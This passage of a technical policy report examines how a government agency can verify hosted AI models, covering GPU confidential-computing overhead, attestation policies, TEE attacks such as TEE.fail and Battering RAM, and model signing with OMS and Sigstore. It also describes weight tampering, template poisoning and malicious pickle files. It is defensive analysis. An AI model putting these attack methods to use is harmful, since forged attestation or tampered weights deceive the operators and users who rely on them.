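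The 34–39% loss has a similar cause. Standard serving software usually copies finished tokens back to the processor while the GPU works on the next ones, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss by moving the copying to a separate thread.

Encrypting NVLink traffic reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10–18%, a loss that software can't remove. This mainly affects training and the first stage of answering a prompt, when the GPUs exchange the most data. Long answers spread the slowdown from that first stage over more tokens. Civil servants who ask a chatbot short questions may get answers closer to 256 tokens than 2,048, so Luxembourg's agency should test its own pattern of use before relying on the 3% figure.

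Other measurements support this range. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead for a Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell. Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode on an H200, a Hopper GPU, cut the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 62.8% when it handled one request at a time and by 35.0% when it handled 64. Their result is close to Asad and Grunseid's for a small model on standard software. An agency that uses the wrong software version could easily lose ten times as much performance as necessary.

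Starting a model also takes longer in confidential mode. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the processor to a GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6, so loading 100 GB of weights would take about 29 seconds instead of two. The delay matters little if the model runs for weeks. Confidential mode used no extra energy and reserved only 0.7 GB of each GPU's 183 GB of memory, but it disables the tools engineers use to find slow code. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that restores those tools, and the agency should refuse to send real data to a GPU running in it.

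### What other makers offer

NVIDIA's GPUs can send a customer signed measurements that the customer can check against public reference values. Other makers' documents describe somewhat different arrangements.

| Accelerator | What the evidence covers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | GPU firmware, driver and configuration | The customer, Intel or NVIDIA |
| AMD Instinct MI350P | GPU identity, with secure boot for its firmware | The buyer should ask AMD |
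| Google TPUs, from Trillium onwards | Software and firmware on Google's own servers | Mainly Google's other servers |
| Amazon Trainium | Software that the cloud machine started | The customer or Amazon's key service |

AMD advertises secure boot, a DICE-based identity and attestation for the Instinct MI350P, and suggests combining it with a processor that supports AMD's own TEE. These are the right features, but the source is a sales sheet. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* gives a more detailed method for a different product, the Alveo MA35D video-processing card. It explains how a verifier can compare the card's measurements with a signed reference file. A buyer of Instinct GPUs should ask for the same kind of file, the certificate chain and a way to check for revoked keys.

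Google designs its TPUs and runs them in its own data centres. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists Caliptra as the part of that architecture that covers chips such as TPUs. For Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data in Google's cloud, Google says the TPU platform has protections "comparable to a typical TEE". The service's servers attest to one another before exchanging data. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that both CPU and TPU workloads rely on an AMD-based TEE, but Google's wording suggests a different arrangement for the TPUs. In either case, attestation between two Google servers protects against one bad server more than against Google itself.

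A customer who wants to check a GPU independently can also rent NVIDIA hardware from Google. Google Cloud combines Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs for Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

Amazon's Nitro system, which controls its cloud servers, can sign a report of the software that a virtual machine started, including on machines with AI chips. The customer can tell Amazon's key service to release a decryption key only if the measurements in the report match the expected values. But Nitro produces the report, which contains no measurements signed by Amazon's Trainium AI chip, so the customer has to trust Amazon to check the chip's firmware.

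### A policy for accepting a report

The agency has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. A short policy for an Intel server with NVIDIA GPUs could read:

- **What must pass.** We release the key that decrypts the weights, and send data, only after the processor and every GPU have passed.
- **Processor.** The report must have a valid Intel signature and the nonce we sent. The virtual machine must match the image we registered, with debugging off and all required security updates installed.
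- **GPUs.** Each certificate chain must end at our own copy of NVIDIA's root, with no revoked certificates. The nonce and all measurements must match. The driver and VBIOS versions must be on our approved list, and each GPU's identity must be on our delivery record.
- **Age.** We accept a result for five minutes. We ask for a new one after every restart, reset, repair or update, and at least once a day.
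- **Mismatch.** We withhold the keys, stop sending data and shut down the virtual machine. We restart it only after finding the cause, and never approve a new measurement just because the machine reports it.
- **Service outage.** We retry, but do not admit new machines. Machines that passed within the past 24 hours may continue until that period ends.

The five-minute limit matches Intel's sample token, which expires after 300 seconds. NVIDIA's hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, so a GPU that has kept running will normally report the same measurements at each daily check. The daily check can still reveal that somebody has replaced the GPU or that NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. It would not detect a physical attack that extracted the attestation key, and the GPU's measurements do not identify the model weights in its memory.

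An allowance longer than 24 hours would keep the chatbot available through a longer outage but would also give a GPU with a revoked certificate more time to run. Intel's service returns no token if NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable. Intel warns that customers without an NVIDIA access key have no guarantee of availability and may face limits on their requests.

A state that hosts its own model could therefore be unable to start it because an American company's server is down. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids sending each report to NVIDIA, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference manifests and revocation data. The agency could keep dated copies of both to use during an outage. It should store them outside the control of the people who run the GPUs, since an operator could otherwise hide a revocation by supplying an old copy.

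## How far a valid attestation report can be believed

A report can pass every check in the agency's policy and still be false. Strictly, it proves only that somebody signed certain measurements with a key that the chip maker had certified. To conclude that the machine receiving its data is in the reported state, the agency also has to assume that:

- the signing key has never left the chip;
- the report comes from the machine that will receive the data;
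- the chip maker is honest, and nobody has hacked or coerced it;
- the reference values describe sound firmware, and the measurements cover everything that could do harm.

### Stolen signing keys

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (October 2025) that an attacker can extract a signing key from a chip. They used equipment that cost under $1,000 to take attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of its operating system, both of which a data-centre operator has.

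Anyone holding such a key can sign whatever measurements they like, on any computer. The team forged a processor report, presented it with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, and ran two applications without TEE protection, one of them a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation, although the team had not broken into a GPU. A customer would have noticed nothing, because the forged report had a real signature and a valid certificate chain.

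The weakness lies in how server processors encrypt memory. Data $P$ written to address $a$ under key $K$ becomes

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value until the key changes. Someone watching the connection between processor and memory can recognise these repeats and learn secrets from them. Intel's older design for PCs avoided the repeats, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server design supports 1 TB.

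TEE.fail extends WireTap, which several of the same researchers disclosed about a month earlier. A separate team published a related attack, Battering RAM, at about the same time as WireTap. All three attacks use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. SGX, in the table, is an Intel TEE that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | What the device does |
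|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Reads encrypted traffic |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirects memory accesses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads encrypted traffic |

The move to DDR5 matters because current servers use DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists affected processors up to the Xeon 6, which Asad and Grunseid's server used when they benchmarked confidential mode. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's secret key from a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

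### What the chip makers say they protect

Intel and AMD both replied that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that their products do not claim to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations. Intel (2026) sets out what its memory protection covers:

| Attacker's aim | Software attack | Physical attack |
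|---|---|---|
| Read memory | Protected | Partly protected |
| Alter memory | Protected | Unprotected, or partly protected in a stronger mode |
| Replay old contents | Protected | Unprotected |

Intel had earlier used looser wording in a white paper, which said that TDX strengthened defences against limited forms of physical attack, including active attacks on the memory connection. A customer who read it could reasonably have expected more protection than the table describes.

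A company may still act on attacks it calls "out of scope." AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes released in December 2025 for a different flaw that also requires physical access. AMD could fix that flaw in firmware, but Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's physical security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain firm Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric entry and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, which would make it hard for an outsider to reach a server. Attestation still helps protect this customer against remote intruders and administrators who never enter the server room.

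It is a weak answer when the operator is the party being checked. A regulator examining a company's own data centre, or a government examining a rival's, must assume the operator can open the servers. Schneier argues that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) should withstand.

Luxembourg's agency is in a position closer to the cloud customer's, since the state runs the computing centre, but it would still have to consider a dishonest technician. Battering RAM also mentions police and people who tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping as possible attackers, according to SecurityWeek. The test on delivery could easily miss a doctored module.

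GPUs have similar limits. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against devices attached to the GPU board's wiring, according to *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, a blog post by the cloud company Chutes.

### No hardware fix, and more attacks

Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Intel suggests that programmers change their software to mix fresh random values into sensitive data each time it writes that data, which uses extra memory. Newer GPUs don't solve the problem either. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's B100, unlike the H100, encrypts its own memory, but an attacker who forges the processor's report can bypass the GPU's protection altogether.

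In May 2026 a further attack removed the need for physical access on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of a Milan processor using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host machine, including its stored firmware, but AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect customers from such a host.

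The root secret matters because AMD derives a separate secret for each firmware version from it. In simplified form, with versions numbered from 0 to 255,

$$s_{255} = \text{root}, \qquad s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Firmware of version 10 receives $s_{10}$. If an attacker breaks into that version, they can compute $s_9$ and below but not $s_{11}$, so a customer who insists on version 11 should be safe. With the root secret, an attacker can compute all 256 values and forge a report for any version.

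AMD told the researchers that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This is unconvincing, because AMD's remedy for the earlier flaw was to let customers check the firmware version in the report, and the new attack lets the operator forge that version. Shen and Qin have published working code, so a customer who doesn't trust the operator should refuse Milan processors.

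Data can also leak when the report is accurate. TDXRay, another 2026 attack, recovers users' prompts by observing which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses while it splits text into tokens. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope for its own TEE, and advises developers to follow existing best practice. The agency's policy would not detect the attack, because the firmware and the virtual machine are what they should be.

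### Tying a report to a machine

TEE.fail also showed that only the software in the confidential virtual machine links a GPU's report to the machine that presents it. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can therefore replace that software and present a report from a GPU in another building.

A stronger link would require the GPU to sign a key for its own encrypted session and the customer to encrypt data directly to that key. A borrowed report would then be useless, because only the GPU that signed the report could read the data. Current systems decrypt prompts inside the virtual machine before passing them to the GPU, so they would need substantial redesign.

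A simpler measure is to accept only known chips. Intel's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor's identity, so an agency that keeps a list of its own processors can reject a report signed with a key stolen from any other. It can use its delivery record to check GPUs in the same way. An attacker would then have to steal a key from one of the agency's own processors, but could still answer a check on one GPU with a reply from another in the next rack.

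A customer renting machines has no such list, so somebody else has to vouch for them. Sakurai's scheme has the owner sign a certificate for each processor's identity, which the verifier compares with the identity in the attestation evidence. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds to a TDX check. Several other schemes take a similar approach:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
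|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor (Intel, AMD and Arm) | Any organisation that owns machines | A prototype; Sakurai tested Arm only in emulation |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement (Intel) | The owner, or somebody acting for it | Doesn't cover other makers' processors |
| Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (AMD) | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Not clearly open to other organisations |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, through a TPM | Adds 300–550 milliseconds and any flaws in the TPM |
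| Proof of Cloud | Human witnesses from several organisations | Somebody has to verify each processor in person |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes signed statements of server ownership and leaves customers to decide which signers to trust. The format has no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default, so an owner could sell a server after a year and still be named as its owner. The draft recommends a factory reset on sale, which gives the processor a new identity and makes the old statement useless, but the seller has to remember to do it.

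The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft and Amazon sign evidence that a virtual machine is running in their clouds, but Google did not for its ordinary TDX machines. Google's firmware files are public, so someone could run them on their own hardware and produce a report that appeared to come from Google. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

These schemes help a customer who trusts the owner, but the owner's signature proves very little if the owner is under suspicion. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance as combining two roots of trust, the chip maker's and the data-centre operator's, but the customer still depends on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware.

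### Dependence on the vendor

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each certify their own chips' keys, publish the reference values and decide which certificates to revoke. Sakurai notes that a TEE vendor also knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. Someone who controlled a vendor's systems could therefore get a false report through verification in several ways.

| Vendor's task | Possible abuse | How a customer might notice |
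|---|---|---|
| Certifying keys | Certify a key that is not inside any chip | By finding an unexplained entry in a public record of certificates |
| Publishing reference values | Approve altered firmware for one customer | By comparing values with other customers |
| Revoking certificates | Leave a stolen key valid | By learning of the theft from somebody else |
| Revoking certificates | Block a working machine | The machine stops passing |

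A government could also compel a vendor to help. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, which the US government can use to demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. It issued over 11,000 in 2023. The engineer calls obtaining chip keys this way speculative, and a demand for records may not cover a signing key. But all three vendors are American, so a foreign ministry can't rule out other US legal orders.

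Even an honest vendor's reference values may leave something out. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs. Shen and Qin cite research from 2025 in which a malicious host used such tables to run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. This was possible because the start-up measurement did not include the tables. Measuring them helps only if the verifier also has reference values for them.

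Public logs can make secret exceptions harder. The vendor would enter every firmware release in a list that nobody can edit without detection, and verifiers would reject any release missing from it. This check takes little computation. If the log is a tree of hashes with a million entries, about 20 hashes prove that an entry is present. Everyone could then see a special version made for one customer, but somebody would still have to examine what it does, which can be difficult. For example, outsiders can inspect Google's published firmware file, but Google has not released the source code, so they would have to reverse-engineer the file.

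Using several independent vendors or operators helps catch false answers, but it makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose three operators run the same model and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If the customer compares their answers, a false one can go unnoticed only if all three are compromised, which has a chance of $0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$. But any one of them could leak the input, and the chance of at least one being compromised is $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$. These figures assume that failures are unrelated, but TEE.fail affects both Intel and AMD.

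A check that does not rely on the vendor's keys would be more independent. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising a GPU by small differences in its memory timing and combining this with evidence of its network location. The method works on consumer cards without a TEE. It could help identify a chip but would not reveal altered firmware.

### Seals, inspections and revocation

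Physical safeguards have to prevent or record even brief access, because an attacker can keep using a stolen key after removing the device used to steal it. The Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. If a technician attached a device for one hour during a 30-day month, a single unannounced inspection at a random time would have a 1 in 720 chance of finding it.

Tamper-evident seals are more useful than occasional visits because a seal broken between visits stays broken. They are cheap, but every memory replacement then needs a witness and a new seal. Someone could forge a seal, so each one needs a unique pattern that the inspector has photographed. If the operator is the party being checked, the inspecting side has to apply the seals and keep the photographs itself.

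The order of work matters too. For an Intel server, the agency could inspect the memory modules, seal the case, perform a factory reset and only then record the processor's new identity. The agency would then reject reports signed with a key stolen during shipping, because they would carry the old identity.

Revocation deals with thefts discovered later. Under Sakurai's scheme, the owner can revoke its own certificate for a machine immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD to investigate. The agency could do the same by deleting the processor from its list as soon as it found a broken seal. A theft that left no trace would stay hidden unless the forged reports revealed it, for example by placing the same processor in two buildings at once.

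## Signing model weights and checking the signature

Attestation can show that the agency's machine is sound, but the weights the agency copies onto it come from somewhere else. To check them, the agency needs a reference from Mistral, ideally a digital signature. An open model is usually a folder containing the weights in several parts, some settings, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that covers the whole folder with one signature.

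### One signature for a whole folder

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process with four steps:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, which the developer publishes beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.

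For files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the manifest $M$ and signature $\sigma$ are

$$M = \big((p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_K(M)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $K$ is the private key. If the developer signed each file separately instead, somebody could combine the weights of one release with the settings of another, and every signature would still be valid.

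To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the list, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS tool. Suppose the agency downloads a model with two weights files, a settings file and a tokenizer.

| What somebody did to the folder | Signature on the manifest | Files on disk | Result |
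|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | All four match | Pass |
| Changed one weight in the second weights file | Valid | Second weights file differs | Fail |
| Added a script | Valid | Four match, one is not listed | Fail, unless the user chose to ignore unlisted files |
| Changed a weight and edited the manifest to match | Invalid | Not compared | Fail |
| Changed a weight and signed a new manifest with another key | Valid only under the other key | All match the new manifest | Fail, if the user specified whose signature to expect |

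Version 1.1.0 of the tool added the option to ignore unlisted files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The option is convenient if the folder also holds the agency's own notes. But some models come with Python code that runs when a user loads them, so an unlisted file can do harm.

The developer can also leave files out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, which model hubs often treat as editable and leave unsigned. Signing only the weights doesn't stop this attack. It fails if the developer signs the whole release, including the templates, and the user verifies everything at the time of use.

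An insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

### Whose key signs the model

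OMS works with several kinds of key. A developer can generate a key pair and give users the public key directly, or a certificate authority can certify the key so that users do not have to obtain each developer's key separately.

The third choice is Sigstore, an open-source signing service that also handles ordinary software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how it signs a model. The developer, or the computer job that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that identity. Sigstore's tool signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a tamper-evident public log. The log shows that the model was signed before the certificate expired, so users can still verify it years later.

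These choices differ most when a key is stolen.

| Choice | What a thief can do | How the developer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-held key | Sign any model, for as long as users trust the key | Reach every user with a new key and convince them that it is genuine |
| Certificate authority | Sign until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it | Ask for revocation, which protects only users whose software checks for it |
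| Sigstore | Very little with an expired key; with the developer's login, sign any model | Take back the account, find the false signatures in the log and warn users |

With Sigstore, the developer has to protect an account instead of a key. Someone who steals the account can make signatures that pass verification, but these are recorded in a public log. The developer will notice them only by monitoring the log, as Sigstore advises. Even after the developer recovers the account, the thief's signatures still show the developer's identity, so users need a list of hashes to reject. Most of Sigstore also relies on a single elliptic-curve algorithm, although Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) reports work on quantum-resistant alternatives.

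Sigstore is well suited to public hubs, whose users can't exchange keys with every developer. Luxembourg's agency has only one supplier, Mistral, which could give the agency a public key when they sign their contract and keep the private key in a hardware device. The OMS tool supports keys stored this way.

### Hashing a terabyte

Verification requires reading and hashing every byte of the model. At 2 GB per second, a 1 TB model takes $1{,}000 / 2 = 500$ seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so hashing a single file can use only one processor core.

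The remedy is to cut the file into pieces and hash them at the same time. In a tree of hashes, the computer hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. With $w$ cores that each hash at speed $r$, and a disk that reads at speed $d$, a model of size $S$ takes about

$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{S}{w\,r},\ \frac{S}{d}\right)$$

Sixteen cores at 2 GB per second each could hash 1 TB in 31 seconds. If the disk reads only 10 GB per second, the check takes 100 seconds, and more cores won't help. A tree also makes later checks faster. If one of a thousand 1 GB pieces changes, the computer rehashes only that piece and about ten short values above it. The tree's final value differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the developer and the user must agree on the method.

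The OMS tool uses a simpler version, in which the manifest can list the hash of each piece. An early copy of Sigstore's documentation lists 1.8 seconds as the time to verify a 14 GB model, or nearly 8 GB per second. At that rate, 1 TB would take just over two minutes.

Two designs published in October 2025 move the hashing to the GPU. One of them, Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, hashes the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory. In tests using SHA-3 on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters (8.6 GB), Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 was up to 269 times as fast as sequential hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. With SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions to speed up, it was at most 30 times as fast on the A6000. On an A100 data-centre GPU, it was 52 times as fast for the largest model. Part of the gain comes from hashing in parallel, which a processor with many cores can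 also do.

The other design is from Intel Labs. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) hash models on Intel GPUs and plan to place the check inside a TDX trusted execution environment. They write that the time to verify a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, but they report no timing for a particular model and GPU, so the design's speed is hard to compare with Sentry's. The hardware attestation also depends on TDX Connect, Intel's version of the TDISP standard for linking processors and accelerators.

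Data transfer speed limits both designs. Spoczynski and Melara put the connection between processor and GPU at 32 GB per second, so 100 GB takes at least three seconds to arrive, however fast the GPU can hash. Asad and Grunseid found that the transfer takes far longer in confidential mode.

An eight-minute check at start-up matters most to a cloud service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking 10,000 model variants of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours of sequential hashing.

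### What a signature can record

A signature can cover claims about a model as well as its files. CoSAI sorts signing practice into three maturity levels:

1. **Basic artifact integrity.** The developer signs the model as a single object. Luxembourg could confirm that its copy matches Mistral's release.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Each signature also links a model to the ones it came from. If a contractor fine-tuned Mistral's model for the civil service, the agency could trace the result back to the original.
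3. **Structured attestations, provenance and policy.** The developer also signs details of the model's training and test results in a form that software can read. The agency's servers could then automatically refuse any model without an approved test result.

At every level, the user still has to decide whether to believe the signer. A developer can sign a false test score, and the signature will be valid. CoSAI argues that users can at least trace a signed falsehood to its signer and stop trusting them. The higher levels also depend on every supplier in the chain. If Mistral signed its release but the contractor did not record which version it started from, the agency would reach only the first level.

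### Who signs today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but only a signature or hash from Meta could show that it matches Meta's release.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a company identity, though IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, so developers don't have to change how they work.

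Hugging Face has improved the security of uploads instead. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that since June developers have been able to publish from automated build systems without storing a secret access key. This removes a key that could be stolen, but it doesn't help downloaders check the files they receive. The hub can also mark signed changes as "verified". In an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, staff confirmed that the hub did not publish users' public keys at a common address, so outsiders could not easily repeat the check. Relying on the hub's own check seems rather weak after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

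Little public evidence suggests that Mistral, Meta or the leading Chinese developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, routinely sign their releases with OMS. A buyer should assume a download is unsigned until the developer supplies a signature and says whose identity or key to expect.

Buyers and hubs could change this. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with two software registries and a container registry. Mandatory signing increased the number of signatures, and dedicated tools improved their quality. Developers who started signing also tended to continue. The study predates OMS, but it suggests that a government could substantially increase signing by making signatures a condition of purchase.

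### Signatures that nobody checks

Model producers have been quicker to sign weights than users have been to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task.

People might skip the signature check described in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* because it takes several steps. The user must find a 64-character profile number, use it to look up the model's version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the verification tool. NVIDIA's software automatically compares checksums, which can catch a damaged download, but it does not automatically check the signature.

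An add-on for Kubernetes can make the check compulsory by preventing an application from starting if verification fails. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the add-on as an early version. It checks only applications that carry a certain label when they are created, so an application goes unchecked if an administrator leaves the label off, by mistake or on purpose.

The verification tool can fail too. In version 1.0 of the OMS tool, a bug made the command-line program report success even when a signature was bad. Any automated system that relied on the program would have accepted an altered model. Sigstore fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. The agency can guard against such mistakes by regularly changing one byte in a test copy of the model and confirming that its system does not load it.

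### A valid signature on the wrong model

NVIDIA uses one certificate for all its models. The verification command in its instructions takes a folder, a signature and that certificate, but not the name or version of the model the user expects. Someone who controls the download could therefore supply an older NVIDIA model with a known fault, together with its genuine signature, and it would pass verification.

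Impostors can also sign their own models. Sigstore will correctly certify that a model came from an account called "rnistral", which a hurried reader may misread as "mistral". IBM's instructions avoid this by giving the exact identity and identity provider to enter, because a tool that accepted any valid signature would not protect against impostors.

The agency can close both gaps by agreeing with Mistral on a single hash for each approved release. CoSAI suggests computing this hash from the whole manifest, so that a short value identifies every file in the model. If the contract or a signed release notice contains the hash, the agency can detect an old version or an impostor's model because its hash will not match.

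### Weights that change after signing

Many users alter the developer's signed weights before running them, often by quantising them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB with 16-bit weights but about 35 GB with 4-bit weights. A weight of 0.137 might become 0.125, the nearest value that four bits can represent on the chosen scale. The model's answers usually change only a little, but the hash of every weights file changes completely, so comparing hashes can't distinguish quantisation from sabotage.

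*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the problem a "verifiability gap". Full fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, has the same effect. Some lighter methods, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small additional file. The agency can then check the original weights against Mistral's signature and the additional file against the contractor's, provided there is also a record of which weights and file belong together.

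For quantised weights, the agency has several options:

- Ask Mistral to publish and sign a quantised version, which is the simplest if Mistral offers the right size.
- Verify the original, quantise it on a trusted machine and sign the result with the agency's own key.
- Accept another company's quantised version, but repeat the conversion with the same program and settings and compare the hashes. This works only if the conversion gives exactly the same output every time.

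The second option takes some computing time and makes the agency responsible for the conversion software. It is still safer than downloading a stranger's quantised copy, which could contain altered weights even if the uploader signed it.

### Files that run code

Model files can carry malicious code, for example when they are saved in Python's pickle format, which has long been common for weights. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding data, and those instructions can include calls to other programs. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a weights file to copy passwords or open a connection to another computer. A signature identifies who signed the file but does not make it safe to open.

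The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed in 2022, avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of the recently created, popular Hugging Face repositories it examined, with 9,544 such files in total. *PickleBall* (2025) found that developers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model to safetensors. Repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month.

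*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports much lower use of safetensors than *DITTO* does, at 6.6% of Hugging Face models released with weights. It covers about two million models, many of them obscure, so *DITTO*'s figure is probably a better guide to what an agency would download.

Hugging Face scans pickle files, but users must often judge for themselves whether a file is safe. Of the 8,859 files in *DITTO* with a valid scan result, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Accepting only files labelled "safe" would therefore reject about a third of them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that general malware rules matched 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, or about 7%, but most matches came from file-type markers and traces of virtual-machine software, not from confirmed malware.

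A ban on pickle files is easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging each file. The agency could require safetensors in its contract and delete any pickle copies that arrive with the model. If only a pickle version exists, a technician can verify its signature, convert it to safetensors on a machine with no secrets or network connection, and sign the new files with the agency's own key.

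## Confirming that the signed weights are the ones running

A valid signature shows that the file on the agency's disk came from Mistral. But the chatbot runs on the weights loaded into GPU memory, and the GPU's attestation report covers only firmware and settings. An operator could check one file and load another, perhaps to sabotage the chatbot or to save money with a smaller model.

### Hashing the weights as they load

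Software that the processor has already measured can hash the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this for a server program with public source code and secret weights. The processor measures the virtual machine, including the program. The program then hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to the attestation evidence, for example in a field of the processor's report that software can fill in. A customer who has examined the source code can trust this hash, because altering the program to give a false one would change the virtual machine's measurement.

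The program must use exactly the bytes it hashed. If it hashes a file and later reopens it to load it, an attacker can swap the file in between. Spoczynski and Melara warn about this gap, but their sample code for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, hashes the file and then reads it from disk again.

The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) closes the gap by hashing the data in protected memory and passing those same bytes to the model software. It treats the weights, tokenizer, settings and LoRA adapter this way. It also checks how strongly the adapter applies. Each adapted layer computes

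$$f(h) = W_0h + \lambda B(Ah)$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ holds the original weights, $A$ and $B$ come from the adapter, and $\lambda$ is a scale factor. Setting $\lambda$ to zero would switch off the adapter while every weights file still had the right hash. The test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the cost for a large model on several GPUs.

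### From manifest to answer

Suppose the agency has checked Mistral's signed manifest and put its hash, $h_M$, on a list of approved models. One question to the chatbot could then go as follows:

1. The virtual machine starts, and the processor measures it. The software inside checks the GPUs' attestation.
2. The loader hashes the weights and stops if the result differs from $h_M$.
3. The loader generates a signing key pair and keeps the private key inside the virtual machine.
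4. The agency's verifier sends a nonce $n$. The loader puts $d = H(h_M \,\|\, pk \,\|\, n)$ in the free field of the processor's report, where $pk$ is the public key. The processor signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the report, recalculates $d$ from the hash it expects, and accepts $pk$.
6. A civil servant sends a prompt $x$ over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The model produces an answer $y$, and the virtual machine signs $h_M$ together with the hashes of $x$, $y$ and the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.
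7. The civil servant's software checks the signature. The agency keeps it with the processor's report so that an auditor can repeat the check.

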